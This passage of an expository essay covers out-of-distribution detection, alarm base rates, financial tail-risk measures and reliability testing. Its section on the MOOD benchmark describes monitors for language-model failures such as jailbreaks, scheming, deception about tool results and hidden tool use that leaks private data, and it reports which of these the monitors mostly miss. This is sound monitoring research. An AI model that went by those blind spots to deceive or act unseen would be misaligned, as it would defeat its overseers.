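The examples so far have specified what the new inputs look like. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that no detector trained only on familiar data can approach the best possible error rate for every kind of unfamiliar input, however much of that data it has.

Familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, which makes them hard to tell apart. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and unfamiliar ones from 1 to 3. Inputs between 1 and 2 could be either. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, accepting everything in that range causes errors on 0.5% of inputs, while rejecting it causes errors on 49.5%. If 99% are unfamiliar, the figures are reversed. The best rule therefore depends on the share of unfamiliar inputs, which we can't estimate from the training data because they contain none.

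Detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 except for one tiny gap, and all unfamiliar inputs fall into that gap. Any finite training set leaves spaces between neighboring examples, and the gap could be in any of them. A detector that rejects inputs in all of these spaces will reject nearly every new familiar input, but one that accepts them may miss every unfamiliar input. More data narrows the spaces, but they may still be wider than the gap.

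Fang and colleagues proved that, for models of limited complexity, no training method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in every case where they don't overlap with familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extended this result to models of any complexity. If a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no training method achieves an expected error below α(1 − α) in every such case. For α = 10%, that is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error of accepting everything. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved similar results for AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, so the choice of cut-off isn't the only problem.

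These results cover the worst case, and Garov and Chaudhuri show which further assumptions make detection possible.

| Assumption | A rule that works | Is a sample size fixed in advance enough? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | None | No |
| A gap of more than a known distance τ | Accept inputs within τ of a training example | Yes, if familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and familiar density of known smoothness | Accept inputs where the estimated density is high enough | Yes, under the same condition |
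| No overlap, and familiar inputs fill a convex region with a continuous distribution | Accept inputs that lie between training examples | Not with two or more features |

When the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is known, the rule is a nearest-neighbor detector, which flags any input farther than a radius τ from every training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as training data accumulate. But it can need an enormous amount of data, because there are ten billion combinations to cover if each of ten features has ten positions.

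Fang and colleagues also found that typical neural-network detectors can handle all cases without overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Small digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ of them at 32 by 32 pixels, so the guarantee has little practical value. They conclude that designers need different algorithms for different situations because no single one will suit them all. Garov and Chaudhuri add that existing detectors may succeed because real data, or the benchmarks, have convenient properties. If so, good results on one benchmark are weak evidence that a detector will catch a shift that lacks those properties.

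### What share of the alarms is real

A detector that works as designed can also be of little use if new inputs are rare. Suppose that 100 inputs in a million are new, and that a detector catches 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It raises 80 true alarms and 49,995 false ones, so about one alarm in 626 is real. At one minute per alarm, a reviewer would need about 835 hours to find those 80 inputs.

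The table shows the effect of raising the cut-off, assuming that familiar and new scores follow normal curves with the same spread.

| False-alarm rate | New inputs caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 49,995 | 0.16% |
| 1% | 56 | 9,999 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 27 | 1,000 | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 11 | 100 | 10% |

A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two independent detectors, each with the 80% and 5% rates, would both flag 64 of the new inputs and about 2,500 familiar ones. Together they would catch more than twice as many new inputs as the 0.1% row, with a similar share of alarms being real. Detectors trained on the same data usually make similar mistakes, so the gain in practice is likely to be smaller.

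The timing of alarms can also help. If a million inputs arrive evenly over a day, the detector normally raises about 35 alarms a minute. If all 100 new inputs arrive within one minute, it raises about 110 in that minute, which is 13 standard deviations above normal. A bot attack or a broken camera may cause a burst like this, which is detectable even though each alarm alone is weak evidence.

### MOOD: failures that a safety classifier was never trained on

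Companies often run a safety classifier, or guard model, alongside a chatbot to estimate the probability that a conversation is unsafe. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether OOD detectors help such a classifier catch kinds of failure that its developers didn't foresee. Their benchmark is called MOOD, for "Misalignment Out Of Distribution".

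Existing safety classifiers have already been trained on most known failures, which makes a fair test difficult. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on a deliberately restricted set of 85,164 conversations labeled safe or unsafe. They then tested it on seven kinds of failure that the set left out. In four of them, the prompts themselves were unusual:

- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training;
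- deception about tools, in which the assistant pretends that a failed or nonexistent software function worked;
- hidden tool use, in which the assistant conceals actions such as sending private data to outsiders;
- insecure code.

In the other three, ordinary prompts received unusual answers:

- scheming, in which the assistant reasons that it is being tested and plans for later harm;
- extreme sycophancy, which is flattery at the expense of truth;
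- controlling behavior towards the user.

The main OOD detectors were perplexity and the Mahalanobis distance of the classifier's internal activity. Feng and colleagues added a multiple of the detector's score to the classifier's score, using the largest multiple that didn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. They set each cut-off so that 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations scored above it. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations caught by monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

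| Unsafe conversations | Classifier alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Deception about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
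| Controlling behavior | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Reported average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The headline rise from 39% to 45% compares averages that include the familiar kinds of failure. Over the seven unseen kinds alone, the classifier caught 31% and the full combination caught 39%. Adding the detectors helps, but the combination still misses about six in ten of the unseen failures, including at least 97% of the deception about tools, the hidden tool use and the insecure code.

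Loosening the cut-off gives a similar gain. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the classifier alone averaged 44.1%, close to what the detectors achieved at 1%. At 0.5%, adding both detectors raised the average by only about two points.

Feng and colleagues also compared the detectors with a larger classifier. A monitor that combined both detectors with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 averaged 36.7%. A classifier built on the 32-billion-parameter version, about 20 times larger, averaged 36.0% without them. The detectors helped the small model most on jailbreaks, where they raised detection from 12.4% to 35.9%. They contributed less to its lead on scheming, where the small classifier already beat the large one without them. Even so, gaining a few points clearly takes less compute with detectors than with a much larger model.

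Perplexity failed to detect deception about tools because it was averaged over the whole conversation, and a few odd words barely move that average, just as a few new inputs barely move an average over many. In one example, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a function that calculates mortgage payments, so only a few words are out of place. Combining five classifiers did not help either, because their scores were highly correlated.

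More varied training data helped in some cases. Feng and colleagues trained classifiers on six of the unseen kinds and tested them on the seventh. For the smallest Gemma model, this raised detection of scheming to 70%, compared with 36% for the pooled alarms of classifiers each trained on only one of the other kinds. For jailbreaks and sycophancy, training on six kinds did slightly worse than the pooled alarms.

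To measure false alarms on harmless novelty, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them. With the Mahalanobis detector added, the combined monitor flagged 98.4%, although the cut-off still flagged only 1% of familiar safe conversations. If Swahili made up 1% of safe traffic, the number of false alarms would double. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data reduced the rate to 7.6% without lowering the average detection rate. Correcting for harmless novelty therefore takes few examples once someone has reviewed the alarms and recognized it. But the correction may make *unsafe* Swahili conversations look more familiar too, so detecting them would depend more on the classifier.

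The restricted training set is much narrower than one a company would use, so these percentages don't predict how well a commercial monitor would perform on known failures. They are better evidence about failures that nobody has yet thought to train on.

### Three monitors for landing an aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested monitors for a system that locates the runway in images taken during landing. An image counted as an error if the system missed the runway or marked one in the wrong place. This happened on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated images of runways that weren't in the training data.

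The three monitors used different criteria to reject images. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the range the system was designed for. The second checked for covariate shift by measuring four properties of the image, such as brightness, and rejecting images with extreme values. The third checked whether the network's internal activity resembled its activity on correct detections.

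| Monitor | Errors rejected | Correct results rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating range | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal activity | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The two middle columns are shares of all images. Together, the monitors stopped 48% of the errors but rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have stopped 41% of the errors. Among the images the monitors accepted, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The monitors of operating range and image properties were barely better than random rejection, so whether one of these images was unusual had little to do with whether it produced an error. The internal-activity monitor was more selective, with errors on 38% of the images it rejected. Dario and colleagues conclude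 that monitors like these still reject too many usable images for safety-critical systems.

The image-properties monitor did better when Dario and colleagues damaged the images on purpose. With heavy noise, the runway detector failed on 81.6% of images. This monitor rejected all of those failures, while the internal-activity monitor caught only a small share of them, equal to 4.7% of all images. But the image-properties monitor's rejections didn't reflect how much a change harmed the detector. It rejected nearly every image with light noise, although the runway detector got 68% of those right. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, which hardly changed the four properties, errors rose to 38.6% of images, and the monitor caught fewer than a sixth of those errors.

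## How large the loss is: value-at-risk and expected shortfall in finance

In the runway test, a misplaced box counted the same as a missed runway. The fifth premise likewise considers only how often scores cross the line, not how large the loss is. Banks have long experience with the difference between the frequency and size of losses, because they measure their losses in money and have to survive the largest ones.

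In August 2007, Goldman Sachs announced that its flagship hedge fund had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, the chief financial officer, said the firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates how rare such losses would be under a normal distribution, assuming 250 trading days a year. The last column gives the corresponding figures for the rescaled Student-t with ν = 3.

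| Daily loss beyond | Normal curve: once in | Student-t, ν = 3: once in |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 3 years | 7 months |
| 5σ | 13,932 years | 2.5 years |
| 8σ | 6.4 × 10¹² years | 10 years |
| 25σ | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years | 295 years |

Commentators at the time quoted a figure of once in 100,000 years, which would be about right for a 5.4σ loss.

Dowd and colleagues anticipated the objection that real losses have fat tails. In a footnote, they call this true but irrelevant, since moving the decimal point in the probability a hundred places "makes no practical difference", and they invite doubters to do the calculation. For a single loss, the calculation contradicts their claim. Under the Student-t distribution, the chance of a 25-sigma loss on a given day is about 1.4 in 100,000, so among 1,000 funds with independent losses of this kind, about three a year would have such a day.

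The footnote is more convincing on "several days in a row". If daily losses are independent, even the Student-t produces two such losses in a row only once in about 22 million years, so a heavy tail alone can't explain what Viniar described. Either the losses must have been dependent from day to day, or the σ must have been wrong.

### Many-sigma events as evidence against the model

A large deviation is evidence about which curve is right, and Taleb applies this argument to the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which collapsed in 1998. At least two of its partners called the loss a 10-sigma event. A normal variable exceeds 10σ once in 1.3 × 10²³ draws, while Taleb's alternative, a Student-t with a tail exponent of 2, exceeds 10 units of scale once in 203. By Bayes' rule, someone who began 99.9999% sure of the normal curve should then put the odds against it at about 650 trillion to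 one. If the alternative is the rescaled Student-t with ν = 3, the odds are still about 28 trillion to one.

However, Bayes' rule compares only the models someone has listed. A third candidate is that losses follow a normal curve but the estimate of σ is outdated. If the true σ had risen tenfold since the last estimate, a "25-sigma" loss would be a 2.5-sigma one, which a normal curve produces about once in 161 days. The loss shows that the original model was wrong, but not which part of it.

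Taleb also suggests, as a rule of thumb, rejecting the normal curve after any event beyond four or five sigmas. This suits daily trading data, where a 4σ loss would occur once in 126 years under a normal curve. But a monitor that scores a million requests a day would need a different rule, because even normally distributed scores would exceed 4σ about 32 times a day.

*On the concentration of large deviations for fat tailed distributions* (2012) considers what to conclude from a surprising *average* of many supposedly independent values. With thin tails, the likely explanation is that all the values came from a different distribution than expected. With fat tails, it is more likely that one extreme value moved the average, so an investigator should look for that value instead of a general change. In August 2007, many positions lost money together, which looked more like a general change.

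### August 2007 and the crowded exit

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, tried to reconstruct that week from the outside. They simulated a simple strategy that each day buys the previous day's worst-performing US stocks and bets against the best. It puts equal amounts into both sides, so a rise or fall in the whole market should barely affect it.

| Date | Strategy's return | In standard deviations | S&P 500 |
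|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | −1.16% | −2.2 | +0.62% |
| 8 August | −2.83% | −5.4 | +1.44% |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −5.5 | −2.95% |
| 10 August | +5.92% | +11.4 | +0.04% |

The standard deviations come from the strategy's 2006 returns. Khandani and Lo attribute the losses to one or more large funds selling out in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. Their selling pushed down the prices of the stocks they owned, and buying back the stocks they had bet against pushed those prices up. Other funds held similar positions because they used similar models on the same historical data. They lost money too and cut their own positions, which moved prices further. Once the selling stopped, prices rebounded.

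Khandani and Lo estimate that funds typically borrowed enough to multiply these returns by four. A fund with that much leverage would have lost 1.7% over the week if it had kept its positions, but about 25% if it had closed them on Thursday evening.

The quick rebound is good evidence for temporary selling pressure, since bad news about the companies should have had a lasting effect on their prices. But the evidence is indirect, because Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' trading records and can't tell who sold first or whether anyone was forced to sell. Their simulated strategy also never lost more than 5.5 standard deviations in a day, so it doesn't reproduce the 25 that Viniar reported.

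If Khandani and Lo are right, the funds would have underestimated their risk even with an accurate σ from past data. Past returns came from years when fewer funds held these positions and nobody was selling them all at once. Khandani and Lo call this kind of risk endogenous, meaning it depends on what the investors themselves do. The strategy's average daily return had fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, and funds borrowed more to keep their profits up, which looked safe because measured volatility was low.

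### Tail dependence

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together on average, but in a crisis the extremes matter more. Tail dependence is the chance that one quantity is beyond a quantile, given that the other is beyond the same quantile, in the limit as that quantile becomes more extreme. For two positions with a correlation of 0.5, the table gives the chance that when one has an exceptionally bad day, the other has an equally rare loss.

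| How rare the loss is | Both normal | Both Student-t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1% of days | 13% | 33% |
| Worst 0.1% of days | 5% | 32% |
| Limit (tail dependence) | 0% | 31% |

In a joint normal model, extreme losses in two positions are nearly unrelated, so diversification works best when losses are largest. In the Student-t model, the same random factor scales the moves of both positions, so a turbulent day makes large moves more likely in both. Even with zero correlation, the chance that one position has an extreme loss when the other does approaches 12% as the losses get more extreme. A lack of correlation in past data is therefore weak evidence that two positions, or two safety systems, won't fail together.

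### Two measures of a bad outcome

Value-at-risk (VaR) at 99% is the loss that a portfolio has a 1% chance of exceeding. Like a monitor's cut-off, it is a quantile, so it doesn't measure how large the losses beyond it are. Expected shortfall at 99% is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases.

A gamble from Khandani and Lo's paper separates the two. It pays $100,000 with a probability of 98% and loses $1 million with a probability of 2%, so on average it gains $78,000. The 97.5% VaR is *minus* $100,000, a gain, because the big loss is rarer than 2.5%. The worst 2.5% of cases consist of the 2% that lose $1 million and another 0.5% that win $100,000, which gives an expected shortfall of

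(0.02 × $1,000,000 − 0.005 × $100,000) / 0.025 = $780,000

If the possible loss grew to $10 million, VaR would stay the same and expected shortfall would rise to about $8 million.

VaR can also penalize diversification. Two independent gambles of this kind have a 4% chance that at least one loses, so the 97.5% VaR of the pair is $900,000, although each alone has a VaR below zero. Expected shortfall reflects the benefit of diversification here, since it is $918,000 for the pair, less than the two gambles' separate total of $1.56 million.

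How much the choice matters depends on the tail. All figures in the next table are in standard deviations.

| Measure | Normal curve | Student-t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | 2.33 | 2.62 |
| 97.5% expected shortfall | 2.34 | 2.91 |
| 99.9% VaR | 3.09 | 5.90 |
| 99.9% expected shortfall | 3.37 | 8.90 |

In a normal distribution, values that cross a high threshold usually land just beyond it, so counting them leaves out little about their size. The fifth premise then does little harm as long as damage grows in proportion to the score. In a power-law tail with exponent α, the average value beyond a far threshold is α/(α − 1) times the threshold, however high the threshold is. That factor is 1.5 for α = 3 and 3 for α = 1.5. At α = 1 or below, the average is infinite.

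Damage often grows faster than the score, so how far a score passes the threshold matters even more. Taleb gives the example of a contract that pays 1 − x² a day, where x is the day's market move in standard deviations. In a week with five moves of 1 and two of 0, it earns 2. In a week with six moves of 0 and one of 5, it loses 18. The average move is the same in both weeks, so a trader could predict the average correctly and still go bankrupt.

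### The Basel rules

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the international standards for how much capital banks must hold. From 1996, banks that used their own models for trading risk had to base that capital on 99% VaR. After the 2008 crisis, the Committee's consultation paper *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) criticized VaR for failing to capture tail risk and proposed expected shortfall instead. In a second paper in 2013, the Committee chose the 97.5% level, on the grounds that it would capture about as much risk as the old 99% VaR. The first two rows of the table show this for a normal curve. For the Student-t, the change raises the measured risk by 11%.

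The Committee adopted the new standard in 2016 and revised it in 2019. It requires banks to calibrate expected shortfall to a period of severe market stress, and to assume that positions take from 10 to 120 days to sell, depending on the position. The second requirement partly addresses the problem of August 2007, although a fixed number of days can't reflect how many other funds are trying to sell.

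Ten years later, adoption is still incomplete. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), Canada and Japan have implemented the standard, while the EU has twice postponed it and will apply it from 1 January 2027. The regulation softens the rules until the end of 2029, partly by offering a multiplier to banks whose capital requirement would otherwise rise. MLex's *Bank-specific multiplier to offset Basel III rules put forward by EU Commission* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council had three months from June to object, extendable by another three.

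The UK will apply the new rules for banks' own models a year later, from 2028. Regulation Tomorrow's *Draft SI The Capital Requirements Regulation (Market Risk Transitional Provision) Regulations 2026* (2026) explains that the British regulator did not want to move before other major jurisdictions had confirmed their dates. The European Commission gives a similar reason for its own delays, and both were waiting mainly for the United States. US agencies published a new proposal in March 2026, and the Federal Reserve has scheduled a vote on the final rules for 10 December, according to Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026). The proposal would exempt more banks from the market-risk rules by raising the threshold from $1 billion to $5 billion in trading assets and liabilities.

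Expected shortfall will directly affect only banks that use their own models. The rest apply a standard formula with fixed weights, and the European Commission describes the use of internal models worldwide as very limited so far. One obstacle is a shortage of data, because the rules require a minimum number of verifiable prices over 12 months before a bank may include a source of risk in its main model. The requirement is a sensible response to the second premise, that the cut-off is well estimated, but it is so expensive that the EU is relaxing it.

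### Estimating, testing and imagining the worst losses

A common objection to expected shortfall is that it is harder to estimate than VaR because it depends on the most extreme losses. The typical errors with 1,000 independent daily losses (about four years of data) are as follows.

| Measure | Typical error, normal curve | Typical error, Student-t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | 5% | 12% |
| 97.5% expected shortfall | 4% | 14% |

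So the objection is weak for Basel's change from 99% VaR to 97.5% expected shortfall. The lower level brings in more data, which roughly compensates for expected shortfall's sensitivity to extremes. The gap in error is larger when both measures use the same level. For the Student-t, the error in the 97.5% VaR is only about 8%.

Heavier tails cause a worse problem because the sample probably omits the largest possible losses. Taleb reports an analysis of armed-conflict casualties in which the average from a fitted power law was 3.3 to 3.8 times the recorded average. The fitted average depends on how the curve extends beyond the data, but using the recorded average also requires an assumption, in effect that nothing worse than the past maximum can happen.

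Backtesting, which means checking a forecast against later results, is easy for VaR because a supervisor only has to count the days on which losses exceeded it. Losses exceed a correct 99% VaR on an average of 2.5 days in 250, and Basel's rules put a bank in the worst category at 10. Expected shortfall is harder to backtest because the test has to check the sizes of the losses in the tail, and a year contains only about six days beyond the 97.5% level.

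Backtesting expected shortfall also faces a theoretical obstacle. Forecasting the true mean minimizes expected squared error, but in 2011 Tilmann Gneiting proved that no penalty works this way for expected shortfall. Some critics concluded that expected shortfall could not be backtested, but Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed in 2016 that a suitable penalty exists for VaR and expected shortfall forecast together. Basel's rules avoid the difficulty by setting capital with expected shortfall and backtesting the model with VaR. A bank can therefore pass the test with a model that predicts the frequency of bad days correctly, even if its estimate of the losses on those days is wrong.

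In a stress test, a bank or regulator specifies a scenario, such as a deep recession, and calculates the losses without needing to know the scenario's probability. This helps with what Lo and Mueller (2010), in *WARNING*, call irreducible uncertainty, which no amount of data can turn into known odds. But the result depends on someone thinking of the right scenario. For a hedge fund in early 2007, the obvious scenario was a repeat of August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt. That test would have made Khandani and Lo's strategy look safe, because the strategy lost at most 1.62% on any day that month and gained 6.59% the day after its worst loss.

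The Federal Reserve changed its stress tests in September 2026. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed will ask for public comment on its scenarios and models every year and average the results over two years. Comments may bring in scenarios that the staff hadn't considered, but banks can also argue against scenarios that would hurt them and will know more about what they will face. Averaging makes capital requirements steadier, but if a bank's measured loss jumps from 3% to 7%, the first averaged figure is only 5%.

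### Training a model on its worst losses

Machine learning researchers usually call expected shortfall conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. Ordinary training minimizes a model's average loss over all examples. Tail-loss training minimizes the average over, say, the worst 10%. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published the standard way to compute this in 2000:

ES = the minimum over c of { c + average of max(L − c, 0) / (1 − α) }

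L is the loss on an example and α is the level, here 90%. The value of c that gives the minimum is the VaR. Training can adjust c along with the model's weights, and then only examples with losses above c affect the weights.

No group that makes up 10% or more of the data can have an average loss above the average loss on the worst 10% of examples. If that tail average is low, every such group must also have a low average loss, even if nobody has labeled the group. This guarantee doesn't cover smaller groups or kinds of input missing from the training data.

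Tail-loss training has had mixed results. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) compared training methods on recognizing blond hair in celebrity photographs, where blond men were rare. Ordinary training got about 96% right overall but only 47% in the worst group. Tail-loss training raised accuracy in the worst group to 64%, but overall accuracy fell to about 83%. A method that used the group labels reached 89% in the worst group and 93% overall. One likely reason tail-loss training did worse than this method is that it puts extra weight on all the examples with the highest losses, which include blurred and mislabeled pictures as well as the rare group.

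Another problem is that large networks can fit every training example, so even the worst 10% of training losses are close to zero and the objective has little left to improve. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues found the same problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) with a related method, which minimizes the loss on whichever labeled group has the highest loss. The method helped much more when they stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly.

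In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, tail-loss training uses only the worst attempts. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that this discards the successes from which the system could learn a better strategy. They instead start with all attempts and gradually narrow to the worst ones. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2024) applies tail-loss training to language models and reports fewer toxic outputs on the prompts most likely to provoke them.

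### Guarantees for the worst fraction

Engineers can also use held-out data to bound a model's tail loss without changing the model. This extends conformal thresholds, which control only how often an event occurs. In *Quantile Risk Control*, Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) calculate bounds on the whole distribution of losses that hold with, say, 95% confidence, then find the highest expected shortfall within those bounds.

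The kind of bound makes a large difference. Suppose that losses range from 0 to 1 and that all 1,000 held-out losses are 0. A standard bound that is equally wide everywhere allows 3.9% of future losses to be 1, so the worst 10% could average 0.39. A bound designed for the top of the distribution allows only 0.3%, so the worst 10% could average 0.03. Snell and colleagues therefore use bounds that are tight in the tail. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) uses the same approach to choose between prompts for a language model, which can favor a more reliable prompt over one with a good average but terrible worst cases.

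These guarantees require an upper limit on the loss, because without one a single future loss could be large enough to break any bound based on a finite sample. They also require future inputs to resemble the held-out ones, so they depend on the fourth premise as much as a sigma threshold does.

### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

A bank measures its losses in dollars, but a model's training loss doesn't measure harm. The usual loss, −ln(p), is 9.2 whenever a classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01%, whether the mistake mislabels a holiday photograph or misses a tumor. Training on the tail of this loss therefore reduces confident errors, which aren't necessarily the most harmful ones. If every error instead counts as 1 and every correct answer as 0, expected shortfall adds no information beyond the error rate. With an error rate of 2%, for example, the worst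 10% of cases always average 0.2. To correct the fifth premise, someone first has to assign a number to the harm from each kind of error.

Markets also react to the people measuring them, unlike weather or X-rays, so some machine learning problems are easier than finance. Fraud detection and content filtering are closer to markets, since attackers change their behavior once they learn the threshold. Systems built on the same model resemble the crowded funds of 2007 in that an input that defeats one is likely to defeat the others.

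Finally, a bank measures its tail so that it can hold enough capital to survive large losses, and profits from good years can cover a bad one. A hospital can't hold a reserve that makes up for a missed diagnosis, but it can limit the harm a single failure can cause. Taleb argues that changing one's exposure to an event is usually easier than predicting the event, and many software systems allow this. If a purchasing agent needs approval to spend more than $500, no unapproved purchase can exceed that amount, however heavy-tailed its errors are.

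## How small a failure rate can be shown: testing and safety margins in engineering

A spending limit caps the damage from one failure. Without such a cap, safety depends on failures being rare enough for the number of uses, which is the sixth premise. Engineers who build aircraft, dikes and reactors have long had to justify failure rates of one in 10,000 or one in a billion, and they have worked out how much of that justification can come from testing.

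### The rule of three

Suppose that each use of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, an engineer can state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 such trials, the bound is 3 in 1,000, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Showing that a system fails on fewer than 0.135% of inputs, the share that a normal curve puts above three sigmas, takes about 2,200 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the same claim needs nearly 60% more trials.

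A system that only just meets its target has a 95% chance of failing this test, because a single failure is enough to fail it. Even a system with a tenth of the target failure rate has a 26% chance of failing the test.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble later use, which is the fourth premise, and that the testers recognize every failure. Because it assumes nothing about why the system fails, it applies widely but requires many trials.

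### One failure in a billion hours

For civil airliners, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

A target of one failure per billion hours is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. A system that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in that fleet, and each aircraft has many critical systems. A 10% chance implies about 100 million flying hours in total, which is a thirtieth of what the rule of three requires to confirm the target, so even the fleet's whole working life would be too short to confirm it.

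*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that exactly met this target would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

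Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same slowdown in a real command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testing finds the faults that show up often, but in data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only sure way to rule that out is another long period without failures.

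Other evidence gives limited help. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone with no initial opinion about the failure rate who sees t hours without a failure should put the chance of another t hours without one at 50%. To be 50% confident of a million failure-free hours after testing for a thousand, an engineer must more or less believe the system is that reliable before testing starts. A good development method could justify that belief, but only if it has a long record. If all ten earlier products of a method met their targets, the estimated chance that the next one does is 11 in 12, and in practice nobody knows whether the earlier products met a target of this kind.

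Such systems can still exist. US telephone switches, which contain complex software, reportedly stayed within three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Operators learned this from the record of very many switches in use rather than from tests beforehand.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the argument some 20 years later. Computers had become fast enough for far more simulated testing, so the doubt shifted to whether the test equipment and the procedure for judging each answer could be trusted. Wrongly passing one failure in a million has little effect, but if the procedure overlooks a whole class of failures, no number of tests will reveal them. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, because what testers can show depends on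 the system and the budget. Butler and Finelli give the extreme case of a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each. For that system, their estimate of 1.1 million years of testing falls to about 16 months.

Because very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate, safety standards have mostly not required a numerical failure rate for software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the aviation standard of the time set no numerical target for software errors and instead prescribed good development practice and documentation. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, yet acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is difficult. Some engineers conclude that probabilities have no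 place in arguments about design faults. Littlewood and Strigini disagree, because a calculation that gives little ground for confidence is still useful to whoever has to approve the system. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, adds that the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are often wrong.

### The 10,000-year flood

Dike builders have even fewer trials, since each year gives them only one annual maximum and they can't collect the data faster. By the rule of three, 117 years without a flood show only that the yearly chance is below 2.6%. But unlike a software test that records only "pass" or "fail", a tide gauge records water heights, and moderately high water gives some information about the chance of higher water.

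The sea exceeds a 10,000-year water level once in 10,000 years on average, so the chance in any one year is about 1 in 10,000. The chance that it happens at least once is 0.8% over 80 years and 63% over 10,000 years. A country with 50 stretches of coast that flooded independently would see such a level somewhere about once in 200 years.

The Dutch government long accepted at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of coastal flooding a year. In 1956 the mathematician David van Dantzig used 49 annual maxima to estimate the water level that the sea would exceed with that probability. *Deep uncertainties in sea-level rise and storm surge projections* (2017) describes how he plotted, on a logarithmic scale, how often the sea exceeded each level, and then extrapolated. A straight line on such a plot means an exponential tail, and van Dantzig had doubts about whether the tail was exponential for very long return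 periods.

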